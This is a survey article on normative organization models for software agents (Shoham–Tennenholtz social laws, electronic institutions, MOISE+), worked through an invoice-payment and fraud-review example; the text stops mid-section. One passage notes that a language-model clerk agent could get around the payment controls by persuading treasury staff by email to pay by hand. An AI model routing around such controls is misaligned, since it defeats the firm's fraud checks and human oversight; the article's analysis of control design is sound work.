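# Normative organization models for artificial agents: MOISE, OperA, electronic institutions and their use with language-model agents

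## Roles, norms and organizations made of software agents

A normative organization model is a formal framework for describing an organization whose members are computer programs. The description lists the organization's positions, the work and rules attached to each, and the penalties for breaking those rules. It does not cover how the programs work internally. The best-known frameworks are electronic institutions (1997), MOISE (2000) and OperA (2002). They were built by researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs acting in a shared environment. The ideas have become topical again now that firms deploy programs built on large language models. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) trace the problem of governing such programs back to a 1995 paper about mobile robots, and they use much of the vocabulary of multi-agent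 systems.

The members of such an organization are agents, which are programs that choose their own actions by any method. An agent can be as simple as a short script that decides when to bid in an auction. In a language-model agent, the decisions come from a large language model connected to tools, memory and messages.

### Why the rules moved outside the agents

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the example of a plan at Stanford to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. The robots would get in each other's way. A single programmer could prevent this by writing all the programs together, but nobody controls every robot, and the whole set would need revising whenever a robot joined or left. Alternatively, everyone could program freely and let the robots resolve each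 encounter as it happened, by negotiating or by appealing to a central traffic controller. Without rules set beforehand, however, encounters might be so frequent that requests would overwhelm the controller or the robots would have to negotiate at every step.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed an intermediate approach, the social law, which they credited to earlier work by Moses and Tennenholtz. A social law is a restriction that the designers fix in advance. Every programmer obeys it and can count on the others to obey it too. For example, if each robot keeps to the right of the path, robots avoid head-on collisions without consulting anyone.

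Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (*a*, *φ*), with at most one pair for each action *a*. Each pair prohibits *a* in every state of the world where the sentence *φ* is true. A plan assigns an action to each state, and a plan is legal if it never assigns a prohibited action. The designer looks for a law under which every agent has a legal plan for getting from any state in a chosen set to any other state in that set, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to choose from. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a suitable law is NP-complete in general, and NP-complete problems are widely believed to have no fast general method.

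In their example of robots on an *n* × *n* grid, the choice of law strongly affects how long trips take. One law sends every robot around a single fixed loop through all the squares. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to travel the whole loop, on the order of *n*² steps, to reach a neighbouring square. A second law, for robots that can sense their neighbours, prevents collisions with one-way lanes and priority rules at the junctions. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes roughly *t* + 2*n* under this law, so a trip of *n* steps takes about three times as long.

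Social laws in this form fall far short of describing an organization. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed for simplicity that the same restrictions apply to every agent, so their model has no distinct roles such as clerk or manager. They also assumed that agents obey the laws. A robot loses almost nothing by keeping to the right, but an agent that bids on its owner's behalf may gain a good deal by breaking a rule. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may look irrational to those who are supposed to follow them.

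*Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, describes an open system as one whose agents come from different developers, run on different architectures, represent different parties, pursue their own goals and cannot access each other's internal states. *Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, describes the same situation from the organizer's side. The organizer does not know in advance which agents will join, when they will leave or what their goals are, and it cannot control their decisions or rely on them to comply.

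A rule inside an agent's own code is of little use under these conditions, because outsiders cannot check that it is there and changing it means finding and rewriting every program that contains it. *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) therefore starts from the organization and assumes nothing about the agents' cognitive capabilities. This design principle was demanding in 2003, when a team often wrote all its agents itself. It is well suited to a firm that rents a language model from a vendor, which can read the agent's messages and block its actions but has no reliable way to know its reasons.

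### What a norm contains

Rules defined outside the agents usually apply to roles. A role is a named position in an organization, with duties and rights that belong to whoever fills it, so the purchasing rules stay the same when the purchasing agent is replaced. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre point out in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that norms applied to roles define the organization's structure as well as steering behaviour.

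A norm is an explicit rule that obliges, forbids or permits the holders of a role to do something, usually under a condition and with a deadline. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) lists four parts of a norm, following the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright: who is subject to it, what action it governs, in what circumstances it applies, and whether it commands, forbids or allows the action. Every notation surveyed in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues) specifies an addressee, a behaviour and whether that behaviour is obligatory, prohibited or permitted, but only some add a sanction or conditions that switch the norm on and off.

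The holder of a role violates an obligation by failing to act and a prohibition by acting. A permission allows the holder to act, and never using it violates nothing.

Permission also differs from the power to act. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he performs the ceremony without that promise, the couple are still married, but he may face a reprimand. Similarly, a forbidden payment still transfers the money.

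The reprimand is a sanction, the response that the organization prescribes for a violation. Fornara and colleagues distinguish material sanctions, such as an immediate fine, from social ones, which damage an agent's reputation and last longer. Reputation deters violations only where other agents can look it up and act on it. According to *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), an agent in a commercial setting represents a principal, a person or a firm, and the principal bears the consequences of a sanction such as a fine.

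An organization specification collects roles, their tasks and their norms in one written model that designers keep separate from the agents that carry it out.

### Blocking a violation or responding to it

A specification can list a norm without anyone following it. Designers can make a norm effective through regimentation or enforcement, a distinction that Noriega and colleagues credit Jones and Sergot with first drawing for systems of this kind. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by blocking the action, while enforcement leaves it possible but detects it and responds. Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate both with public transport. In the metro, a barrier stays shut until the passenger presents a ticket. On a train, anyone can board, but an inspector may fine those who have not paid. They add that the barrier does not fully prevent violations, because people can break it.

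A barrier suits a prohibition much better than an obligation, because it can stop an agent from acting but cannot make one act. Grossi and colleagues mention the duty to return a library book within two weeks as a norm that no one can regiment. Software offers a way around this, since a payment system could transfer the money automatically on the due date, whatever the clerk's agent had decided. But the clerk's agent would then no longer have a duty in any useful sense, because the payment system would have taken over the task.

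Grossi and colleagues report a common assumption that, where both regimentation and enforcement are available, regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. They add that researchers have seldom examined such assumptions formally, so this one deserves some caution. Enforcement has more obvious weaknesses. It depends on someone noticing the violation, an agent may find a way to block the sanction, and it comes too late when the harm is permanent.

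### Three kinds of norm conflict

A norm conflict occurs when an agent cannot comply with all the norms that apply to it. The typical case is a conflict between an obligation and a prohibition. Lupu and Sloman, in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, described it for the management of distributed computer systems, where one policy may require a manager to do what another forbids. Two obligations can also conflict if no agent could carry out both at once. A conflict between a permission and a prohibition is milder because, as Santos and colleagues explain, the agent can avoid violating any norm by not using the permission.

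Conflicts also differ in who holds the clashing norms, and this decides what an organization can do about them.

A conflict within a role is between two norms that belong to the same role. Suppose a clerk must pay every approved invoice on time and may not pay any supplier more than 50,000 euros a month. If an approved invoice for 60,000 euros is due this month, no agent can follow both norms. The fault is in the role description, and somebody has to rewrite it.

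A role conflict occurs when one agent holds two roles that are each sound separately but cause problems together. The organization can prevent this by declaring a role incompatibility, a rule that no agent may hold both roles at the same time.

In a conflict between agents, different agents hold the two roles and one depends on the other. Each agent's instructions are consistent, but one agent can comply only if the other violates its own norms. Many definitions in the field do not cover this kind of conflict. The direct conflicts that Santos and colleagues describe, for example, arise between norms that regulate the behaviour of one agent. Noriega and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the regulations of a system be jointly achievable, and a conflict between agents fails to meet it.

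### The invoice case

An invented firm has two roles in its accounts department. A payables clerk must pay each approved invoice by its due date. No money leaves the firm until a fraud reviewer releases it, and the reviewer may not release a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed fewer than 10 days ago. This rule guards against a common fraud, in which someone sends a firm new bank details in a supplier's name and waits for the next payment.

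An approved invoice for 12,000 euros falls due on day 30, but the supplier changes its bank details on day 25. The fraud rule forbids payment until the tenth day after such a change, so the invoice cannot be paid on days 25 to 34.

| Day of payment | Clerk's duty to pay by day 30 | Reviewer's prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 | complies | complies |
| 25 to 30 | complies | violates |
| 31 to 34 | violates | violates |
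| 35 or later | violates | complies |

Suppose first that one agent holds both roles. On day 20 it has no conflict, because it can pay on any day up to day 24 and comply with every norm. If it has not paid by the end of day 24, only days 25 to 30 would still meet the deadline, and the fraud rule forbids payment on all of them. The agent will then either break the fraud rule by paying within the deadline or wait until day 35 and pay five days late.

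In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) hold that two norms conflict only where their contexts overlap. In this case, the contexts overlap on days 25 to 30. But an obligation with a deadline lets the agent choose which day to act, so the overlap causes no conflict while an earlier day remains open. A method that checked only for overlapping dates would report a conflict over an invoice that the agent could still pay on day 24.

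The two norms also concern different acts, paying and releasing, so a program that compared only the names of the actions would miss the conflict. They clash because no one can pay without a release. Olson and colleagues call a conflict indirect when one behaviour entails the other. They rely on a principle of standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, that if doing *p* implies doing *q*, then an obligation to do *p* implies an obligation to do *q*. The duty to pay therefore implies a duty to release, which the fraud rule forbids.

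A reader can see from the two rules that they might conflict, but whether they will conflict over this invoice depends on what the supplier does on day 25. Belchior and da Silva (2017), in *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios*, call such cases runtime conflicts and treat them as a kind that earlier work had not investigated at the design stage.

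Suppose the roles are held by two agents, as most auditors would insist. On day 25 the clerk asks for a release and the reviewer refuses. The reviewer has complied with all its norms, but the clerk can no longer comply with its only one. A program that checked each agent's norms separately would find nothing wrong with either list. The role incompatibility has therefore turned a conflict between roles into a conflict between agents. If the specification prescribes a sanction for late payment, the clerk incurs it because the reviewer complied with its own norms.

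Regimentation can hide the conflict between the fraud rule and the due date. If the payment system refuses any release within the 10 days, while late payment only carries a sanction, the firm will pay the invoice late every time. That is probably the better outcome for this firm, since a late fee costs less than sending 12,000 euros to a fraudster. But it would happen because a prohibition is easier to build into software than a duty, not because anyone decided that the fraud rule outranks the due date.

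## Electronic institutions, 1997 to 2004: rules built into the conversation

Electronic institutions rely mainly on regimentation. Agents in an institution can act only by sending messages, and software between them blocks any message that the protocol does not allow at that moment. The idea goes back to a fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes, which Noriega (1997), in *Agent Mediated Auctions*, used as the model for a computerized auction house. Noriega's colleagues at a research institute near Barcelona later turned the approach into general tools. ISLANDER (2002) is an editor for writing down an institution, and AMELI (2004) runs any institution written in ISLANDER.

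### A fish market in software

The Blanes market sells the local fleet's catch by downward bidding, in which the price drops until a buyer takes the lot. Noriega was just as interested in the rules around the bidding. The market decides who may buy and sell, how sellers present and deliver their fish, and how people behave on the premises, and it makes sure they honour their commitments. Because the market enforces these rules, buyers and sellers do not need to know or trust one another.

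To get the same effect with programs written by strangers, Noriega treated every action as a message. The institution processes only the messages an agent sends, not any beliefs or plans it may have. Physical events follow from these messages. d'Inverno and colleagues compare this to correspondence chess, in which a player moves a piece by posting a letter. In an electronic auction, the buyer's payment follows from the auctioneer's message that the box is sold.

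Buyers in Blanes bid with an electronic device, and Noriega extended that device's function to create the governor, a program that sits between one agent and the institution and filters messages in both directions. The institution's developers write the governors, so they can test them thoroughly without seeing any outsider's code. In the version Noriega's group implemented, no buyer agent could bid early, stall the round or impersonate another buyer, however its owner had programmed it.

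Noriega also wanted an agent's governor to send a default reply, and inform the agent, when the rules required a reply and the agent had not sent one in time. Noriega argued that an institution with such governors could in principle achieve absolute compliance, though simpler devices that only filtered messages might be enough for many applications.

### Messages, scenes and the routes between them

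A designer starts by defining the language agents use. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2004), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, write each message as *ι*(speaker, hearer, *φ*, *t*), where *ι* is the kind of speech act, such as a request or a promise, *φ* is the content and *t* is the time. The designer lists the permitted kinds of act, the vocabulary for the content and the roles that may speak. Only the institution's own staff agents may hold internal roles. The designer can also declare at this stage which roles are incompatible.

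A scene is one bounded activity in which certain roles interact, such as a single auction. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues) defines a scene as a directed graph whose nodes are the states of a conversation. Each arc out of a state is labelled with either a message pattern or a timeout. The conversation moves to the next state when an agent sends a matching message, or when the timeout expires because nobody has sent one. An arc can also carry a constraint based on earlier messages, such as requiring a bid to exceed the previous one. For each role, the definition sets the states at which agents may enter or leave and the minimum and maximum number of agents.

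The standard example is a double auction, in which sellers submit offers and buyers submit demands during the same period and a trade manager then matches them. The version in Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, in *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, has four states:

| State | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *w*0 (start) | A seller makes an offer or a buyer makes a demand | *w*1 |
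| *w*0 (start) | Time runs out with no offers or demands | *w*3 |
| *w*1 | Sellers and buyers make further offers and demands | *w*1 |
| *w*1 | Time runs out | *w*3 |
| *w*3 | The trade manager announces the contracts | *w*2 (end) |

Buyers and sellers may enter at *w*0 or *w*1 and leave at *w*0 or *w*2. Neither *w*1 nor *w*3 has an exit, so an agent that has made an offer cannot leave before the result. An electronic institution forbids any action its scenes do not allow, so the designer did not have to write a norm against leaving early.

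The performative structure links the scenes into a network and determines who may move where. In the double-auction market, traders first go to a meeting room, where the trade manager groups them by the commodity they want. They then move to a trade room, where each becomes a buyer or a seller. The market has one meeting room but can run many trade rooms at once. Agents pass from scene to scene through connectors called transitions. An Or transition lets an agent choose among destinations, while an And transition makes agents wait for one another before entering several scenes in parallel.

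### From a message to an obligation

Scenes determine what agents may send. What they must send later depends on norms, to which Esteva and colleagues give the following general form in *AMELI*:

done(*s*₁, *γ*₁) ∧ … ∧ done(*s*ₘ, *γ*ₘ) ∧ *e*₁ ∧ … ∧ *e*ₖ ∧ ¬done(*s*ₘ₊₁, *γ*ₘ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬done(*s*ₘ₊ₙ, *γ*ₘ₊ₙ) → *obl*₁ ∧ … ∧ *obl*ₚ

Here done(*s*, *γ*) means that an agent has sent a message matching the pattern *γ* in scene *s*. Each *e* is a condition on the values in the messages, such as a price above zero, and each *obl* is an obligation. If agents have sent the first *m* messages, the *k* conditions hold and nobody has yet sent the last *n* messages, then the *p* obligations are in force. The last *n* messages discharge the obligations.

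AMELI splits each norm into two rules, which the agent's governor runs. The first rule fires when agents send the messages that create the obligation. When a buyer accepts an offer of 720 euros, for example, this rule adds the debt to the buyer's pending obligations and creates the second rule with the names and amount filled in. The second rule fires when the buyer pays the 720 euros, and deletes both the debt and itself.

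Each pending obligation specifies only the agent, the message it owes and the scene in which it must send that message, with no due date or sanction. The governor informs the buyer of the debt but cannot make the buyer pay. Esteva and colleagues state only one condition for leaving the institution, which is that the agent no longer takes part in any scene or transition, so a buyer could apparently leave with unpaid debts.

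### A rejected bid

AMELI is much stricter about what agents may not do. Esteva and colleagues report a run in which two buyers and two sellers took part in a double auction under a trade manager. One buyer, BIGWire, tried to submit a demand for 0 units at 18 euros. BIGWire could communicate only with its governor, which forwarded the demand to the scene manager, the program in charge of that auction. A scene manager accepts a message only if it matches an arc leading out of the current state and satisfies any constraint on that arc. The demand violated a constraint, so the scene manager rejected it and the governor reported the failure to BIGWire.

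The trade manager never received the demand, and the auction carried on as if BIGWire had sent nothing. If the demand had been valid, the scene manager would have updated the auction's state and passed the message to the trade manager's governor for delivery.

### Paying an invoice through a scene

In the invoice case, the clerk and the reviewer would meet in a payment scene. The scene reaches a state with an arc for a "pay" message only after the clerk requests a release and the reviewer grants it. The arc for the release has a constraint that at least 10 days have passed since the supplier last changed its bank details. Such constraints depend on earlier messages in the scene, so somebody has to report the change there. If the supplier phones in its new details and nobody enters them, the constraint will not block the payment.

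Suppose a message does report the change on day 25. Neither agent can then break the fraud rule, because until day 35 the reviewer cannot grant a release, even by mistake or under pressure from the clerk, and the clerk has no "pay" message to send.

The clerk's duty is a norm of the general form above. Slightly simplified, it reads:

done(approval, approved(invoice)) ∧ ¬done(payment, pay(invoice)) → ⟨clerk, pay(invoice), payment⟩

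The clerk's governor has listed this obligation as pending since the approval. Nothing happens when day 30 passes, because the entry contains no date. On day 35 the reviewer releases the payment, the clerk pays and the governor deletes the obligation, as it would have if the clerk had paid on day 20. An auditor could tell from the message record that the payment was five days late, but AMELI treats the duty as fulfilled.

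Noriega's default reply would not help here, because if the governor sent "pay" on the clerk's behalf on day 30, the scene manager would reject that message too. A timeout would be more useful. On the due date, it could move the scene to a state in which a finance manager must either waive the waiting period or accept the delay. But a designer will add such a timeout only after noticing that the rules can clash.

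### What ISLANDER checks

ISLANDER gives designers limited help in noticing this. Arcos and colleagues describe four checks it can run on a specification before any agent joins. The first confirms that every element the specification refers to exists. The second confirms that agents can reach every scene open to their role, never get stuck between scenes and can always reach the final scene. The third confirms that, within each scene, every state is reachable and leads to a final state, and every message pattern uses the agreed language. The fourth confirms that agents can reach the scenes where they must fulfil their obligations.

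This fourth check can find one simple kind of conflict. ISLANDER would report an error if clerks had a duty to pay in a scene they could never enter. But the check covers only whether the clerk can reach the scene, not whether the "pay" message will be available there before the due date, so the payment scene passes all four checks.

None of the checks compares one norm with another. Even a program that did would miss this conflict, because the specification expresses the fraud rule only as a constraint on an arc, not as a norm. The program would therefore have no prohibition to compare with the clerk's duty.

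*Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) is a separate proposal that examines norms and scenes together. It allows obligations, which work much as before, and integrity norms, which describe combinations of messages that must never occur. Both can refer to when agents send messages, so a designer can express a deadline. An institution is norm-consistent if at least one complete dialogue through its scenes breaks no integrity norm and leaves no obligation unfulfilled.

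Requiring only one compliant dialogue is a weak test. The invoice case passes because the clerk can pay on day 20, before the supplier changes anything. A dialogue in which no manager approves an invoice would also satisfy the test, since an obligation that never arises cannot remain unfulfilled. The test therefore finds norms that clash in every possible dialogue but misses those that clash only when a supplier changes its details at the wrong time. Esteva and colleagues also acknowledge that the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the messages, even if each variable has only finitely many possible values.

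Shoham and Tennenholtz had set a stricter standard for social laws, requiring that every agent have a legal plan whatever the others lawfully do. Checking the payment scene against that standard would reveal the conflict, because the clerk has no way to comply if a supplier changes its bank details on day 25 and a manager approves its invoice on day 26 for payment by day 30.

Designers can also look for problems by running a specification with trial agents in SIMDEI, a companion tool to ISLANDER. The simulation would reveal late payments only if the designer thought to include suppliers that change their bank details shortly before a due date. Clashes that spread from one scene to another are even harder to find, and researchers studied them from 2007 onwards.

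### The case for and against pure regimentation

Regimentation suits an auction well, because rejecting a bid for zero units harms nobody and requires no fine. The approach was practical enough for the group to build a system that lets buyers' programs bid in several real fish auctions at once.

One objection is that agents give up too much. Once inside, an agent can only follow the protocol, so its one real choice is to accept it or stay out. Arcos and colleagues concede part of this in *Engineering Open Environments*, where they claim to handle only open systems whose members are willing to conform to an explicit set of conventions.

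d'Inverno and colleagues provide material for a reply. In their model, each agent still decides when to speak, what to say, which activities to join and what role to adopt. This is a good answer for markets, where the protocol leaves the decisions that matter most to the traders. A buyer in a double auction can name any price, and a bad choice costs its owner money.

The reply is weaker for the payment scene, where the clerk decides little except when to request a release. Neither agent can depart from the fraud rule, even for a good reason. If someone from the firm has visited the supplier and confirmed the new account in person, the scene still allows no payment before day 35 unless the designer provided for an exception.

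Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, argue that an organization may sometimes prefer to leave violations possible, partly because an agent may break a norm to help the organization. They grant that an environment where nobody can violate a norm inspires more confidence. Noriega is a co-author, so the criticism comes from people who were building electronic institutions themselves.

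They are mainly concerned with norms that an institution cannot regiment because the relevant acts take place outside it. They illustrate this with mWater, an electronic market for water rights that they modelled on Spanish regulations. Water user A sells a right to B for a certain period, and neither registers the sale. A then sells the same right to C for an overlapping period. C registers the purchase, and the water authority approves it. When C tries to draw the water, there is none, because B is already using it.

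The regulations allow this to happen. National law requires the parties to register a transfer within 15 days, but under the local rules registration begins only when the parties choose to start it. The two norms do not strictly conflict, since A and B could have complied with both by registering, but nothing forced them to do so. AMELI has the same gap, because registration takes place in a scene and AMELI cannot force an agent to enter one. A governor also cannot observe B drawing the water.

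One response is to limit the institution's responsibility. In *Engineering Open Environments*, Arcos and colleagues hold that misconduct outside an institution is in principle not its concern. This position is consistent, but it does not help C.

Criado and colleagues instead add scenes in which agents can bring grievances. C files a complaint, and the institution summons A and B. The parties can negotiate or go to arbitration, where a jury makes a binding decision. In the example, the jury finds that A and B failed to register their agreement and that A sold the same right twice, and it sanctions both. Enforcement through these scenes depends on the injured party to report the violation, so it starts only after C has gone without water, and it works only if the institution can identify every agent. Criado and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is incomplete because they had yet to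 specify how arbitration, trust and argument would work within it.

They also describe mixed designs, which block actions that would damage the system and enforce other norms by detecting and sanctioning violations. A firm would probably want a mixed design for its invoices, one that blocks payments during the 10 days but only records late payments and refers them to a manager.

The same division could work for language-model agents, but the firm would have to make them send requests in the fixed format that scenes require. It would also have to block every other route to the bank. If the clerk's agent could email someone in the treasury and persuade them to pay by hand, the request would not go through a scene manager.

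## MOISE and MOISE+, 2000 to 2002: roles, groups and missions

MOISE, the Model of Organization for multI-agent SystEms, specifies the positions in an organization, who may give orders to whom, and who does which part of the work, whereas the designer of an electronic institution specifies its conversations message by message. The original appeared in 2000 and an extended version, MOISE+, in 2002. Two features of MOISE+ bear on conflicts between roles. An agent may hold two roles at once only if the designer has declared them compatible, and the designer can rank one set of tasks above another.

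### From groups and roles to a shared plan

Ferber and Gutknecht had published a simpler model, AALAADIN, in 1998. *Agent/Group/Roles* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) restates it with the three concepts of agent, group and role. Agents play roles, every role belongs to a group, and two agents may communicate only if they share a group. An agent can join several groups, so a broker that belongs to both a clients' group and a suppliers' group can pass messages between them. Agents outside a group cannot see what happens inside it.

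The model also has two constraints between roles. Under a correspondence, an agent that plays one role automatically plays another. Under a dependency, an agent may play one role only if it also plays another. Neither constraint can prevent an agent from holding two particular roles, so a designer could not use them to stop a payables clerk from also serving as fraud reviewer.

The original MOISE described an organization at three levels: what an agent is responsible for when it adopts a role, how roles relate to one another, and how roles combine into groups. Its designers illustrated it with software assistants for the administration of a master's degree. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier criticized it for lacking an explicit global plan and for making its description of the structure depend too heavily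 on its description of the work.

MOISE+ is based on the argument that an organization should specify both its roles and relations and its plans. Agents that have only roles and relations must work out a new plan every time they want to act together, because nothing stores the earlier ones. Agents that have only plans get no guidance when circumstances rule out every plan. MOISE+ therefore has a structural part for roles and groups and a functional part for plans, which a designer can write almost independently. A deontic part connects the two through obligations and permissions.

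### The structure of a soccer team

Hübner and colleagues explain the model with a soccer team. Its roles form a hierarchy in which backs, middles, attackers and the leader are all kinds of player, and the goalkeeper is a kind of back. A sub-role can have more than one role above it and inherits their relations, obligations and permissions. Some roles are abstract, meaning no agent can play them and they exist only to pass on their properties.

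Three kinds of link connect roles. An acquaintance link allows the holders of one role to keep a representation of the holders of another. A communication link allows them to send messages to the others, and an authority link allows them to control them. Authority implies communication, and communication implies acquaintance. Sub-roles inherit links, so a coach with authority over players also has authority over attackers.

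Roles belong to groups, and each group specification sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role and of subgroups of each type. *Spécification structurelle, fonctionnelle et déontique d’organisations dans les SMA* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002), a French version of the paper, uses a football team as an example. A defence group must have exactly one goalkeeper, exactly three backs and at most one leader. The team must have one defence group, one attack group, one or two coaches and exactly one leader, who plays in either the defence or the attack group.

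These rules can give two agents authority over each other. The goalkeeper has authority over the backs, the leader has authority over every player, and the leader may also play as a back. An agent in both roles has authority over the goalkeeper as leader but is under the goalkeeper's authority as a back. MOISE+ has no rule for deciding whose order prevails.

### A plan divided into missions

The functional part consists of schemes. A scheme is a tree of goals with one overall goal at the root, and three operators break a goal into smaller ones. A sequence requires the sub-goals in order, a choice requires exactly one of them, and a parallel step requires all of them in any order. The top of the scheme for scoring reads:

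*g*0 =₀.₈ *g*2, *g*3, *g*4

Here *g*0 is scoring, *g*2 is getting the ball into midfield, *g*3 is getting it into the attacking part of the field, and *g*4 is kicking it at the opponent's goal. The commas mark a sequence. The subscript is a success rate, which changes with experience. In this example, a team that completes all three steps scores about 80% of the time. Further down the tree, the defence passes the ball to either a left or a right middle, which is a choice. Later a middle gets the ball while an attacker moves into position, which is a parallel step.

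A mission is a set of goals that an agent commits to together. Mission *m*2, for example, contains two goals: the left middle has the ball, and the left middle has passed it to the left attacker. An agent committed to *m*2 pursues each goal only after the team has achieved the goals that come before it, so the left middle waits for the ball to reach midfield before trying to get it. Each mission also has a minimum and maximum number of agents.

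Missions can conflict with a plan that offers a choice between goals. *m*2 commits an agent to having the ball on the left, and *m*3 commits an agent to having it on the right. The scheme needs an agent for each mission, but the choice allows only one of the two goals, so whenever the plan succeeds, an agent has committed to a goal that is not achieved. Hübner and colleagues give no rule for whether that counts as a failure.

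### Obligations, permissions and no prohibitions

The deontic part contains obligations and permissions. The obligation obl(*ρ*, *m*, *tc*) requires any agent playing role *ρ* to commit to mission *m* during the periods *tc*, and the permission per(*ρ*, *m*, *tc*) allows it to do so. The periods can be set times, such as Sundays from 2 to 4 p.m., or any time. An obligation implies the matching permission.

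| Mission | Main goals | Role and relation | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*1 | Get the ball in defence and pass it to a middle | Goalkeeper and backs, obligation | 1 to 4 |
| *m*2 | Get the ball on the left and pass it to the left attacker | Middles, obligation | 1 |
| *m*3 | The same on the right | Middles, obligation | 1 |
| *m*4 | Take up a good position on the left and shoot | Attackers, obligation | 1 |
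| *m*5 | The same on the right | Attackers, obligation | 1 |
| *m*6 | Bring the ball into the attacking part of the field | Leader, obligation | 1 |
| *m*7 | Score | Goalkeeper, permission | 1 |

The goalkeeper has permission for *m*7, which contains the root goal, so it may start the scheme. Once it does, the other players' obligations take effect. This gives the goalkeeper some power over its teammates, and Hübner and colleagues offer that power as a reason for an agent to act through the organization's plans.

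Taken literally, the table contains obligations that cannot all be met. The specification obliges each of the team's four middles to commit to both *m*2 and *m*3, but only one agent can commit to each mission, so at most one middle can comply in full.

Later documents repair this in different ways. Under *Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010), an agent must join a mission only while the mission has fewer agents than its minimum. Under *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013), a draft formal definition of the implemented model, the obligation lasts until the mission reaches its maximum. The difference matters for *m*1, which takes one to four agents. Under the tutorial's rule, the other three defenders are free once one commits, whereas the 2013 rule requires all four to join. Hübner also cites an alternative formal semantics for the model by van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2010).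 A firm would have to know which version its software used to tell whether an agent had broken a rule.

The 2002 model has no prohibitions. Withholding a permission partly replaces them, since an agent may not commit to a mission that its role does not permit. In the tutorial's version of the team, which uses a simpler scheme with its own three missions, Rivaldo is an attacker and the simulator does not let him commit to the backs' mission. But because a permission covers a whole mission, a designer cannot use it to forbid one act within a mission that the agent already holds, or to forbid an act only when something has recently happened.

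The 2002 model also lacks sanctions, which later versions added. Hübner and colleagues do not specify how an agent would come to follow or ignore the model's norms.

### Keeping two roles apart

A compatibility, written *ρa* ⋈ *ρb*, allows an agent that plays *ρa* to play *ρb* too. Without such a declaration, the two roles are incompatible. In the soccer team, the designer has declared that the leader may also be a back in the defence group or a middle in the attack group. In the tutorial by Hübner and colleagues, a player named Cafu is both leader and middle in the attack group. The simulator does not allow Cafu to be a middle in the attack group and the leader in the defence group, because the compatibility between leader and middle holds only within a single group.

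This default suits an accounts department. If a designer forgets to consider whether clerks may also review payments, the model keeps the roles apart, and at worst the system rejects a harmless assignment. With the opposite default, the same oversight would let one agent approve its own payments.

However, the model's own rules leave gaps in this protection. Compatibility is transitive. If the firm lets clerks keep the supplier records, and lets whoever keeps those records review payments, the clerk becomes compatible with the reviewer, even though each decision may look reasonable to the person who makes it. Inheritance also widens compatibility. Hübner and colleagues conclude that the leader may play in goal, because the leader may be a back and a goalkeeper is a kind of back.

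Multiple inheritance leaves a larger gap, because the 2002 model has no rule against giving two incompatible roles a common sub-role. A designer could define an accounts supervisor as a sub-role of both clerk and reviewer. An agent in that role would inherit the obligations and permissions of both, and could do both jobs without violating the incompatibility because it would hold only one role. The model also has no check that an agent can meet all the obligations such a role inherits.

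The implementation may also fail to keep roles in different groups separate. The compatibility rule in Hübner's draft compares only the roles that an agent holds within one group, and he lists compatibility between groups as future work. If a firm placed its clerks in a payables group and its reviewers in a risk group, it could not rely on that rule to stop one agent from holding both roles. Putting both roles in the same group would be safer.

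Even without these gaps, incompatibility would do nothing about the conflict between agents that remains once the clerk and the reviewer are separate.

### Ranking missions

The functional part can also rank missions by preference. If it includes *m*1 ≺ *m*2, an agent that has permission for both missions must give priority to *m*1. The two missions can belong to different schemes, so a designer can rank whole schemes by ranking their root missions. In the paper's example, the scheme for attacking down one side of the field takes precedence over the scheme for substituting a player.

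This preference order settles some conflicts between duties. An agent with two duties and time for only one knows which to do first, and other agents can predict what it will do. The order works less well when delaying a duty means failing at it, because Hübner and colleagues provide no rule that cancels or postpones the lower-ranked duty. An agent that follows the ranking may therefore still breach that duty.

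The ranking is also fixed in advance and applies to whole missions. A firm might want the fraud check to outrank prompt payment when a supplier has new bank details, but want an unpaid electricity bill to outrank almost everything. It could express this only by writing separate missions for each kind of case. A preference guides an agent choosing between its own missions, so it cannot settle a dispute between two agents that each hold one of the missions.

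Designers may not have missed the preference among missions much. In the 2013 draft, eleven years after the first description, Hübner still lists it as something to add. The tutorial's sample agent would have had little use for it, because Hübner and colleagues assume that the agent holds a single role and has no goals of its own.

### The invoice case as a scheme

In MOISE+, the clerk and the reviewer would be two roles in one accounts group, with communication links in both directions. The designer would not declare the roles compatible and would give the clerk no authority over the reviewer, so that the clerk could ask for a release but not order one. Authority from higher up needs more care, because if a finance manager has authority over all employees, that authority extends down the hierarchy to the reviewer, and the manager could order a release that the fraud rule forbids.

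The scheme for one invoice could be a short sequence:

settled = checked, released, paid

"Checked" means that the supplier's bank details have stayed the same for 10 days. The reviewer's mission contains "checked" and "released", and the clerk's mission contains "paid". The deontic part would be:

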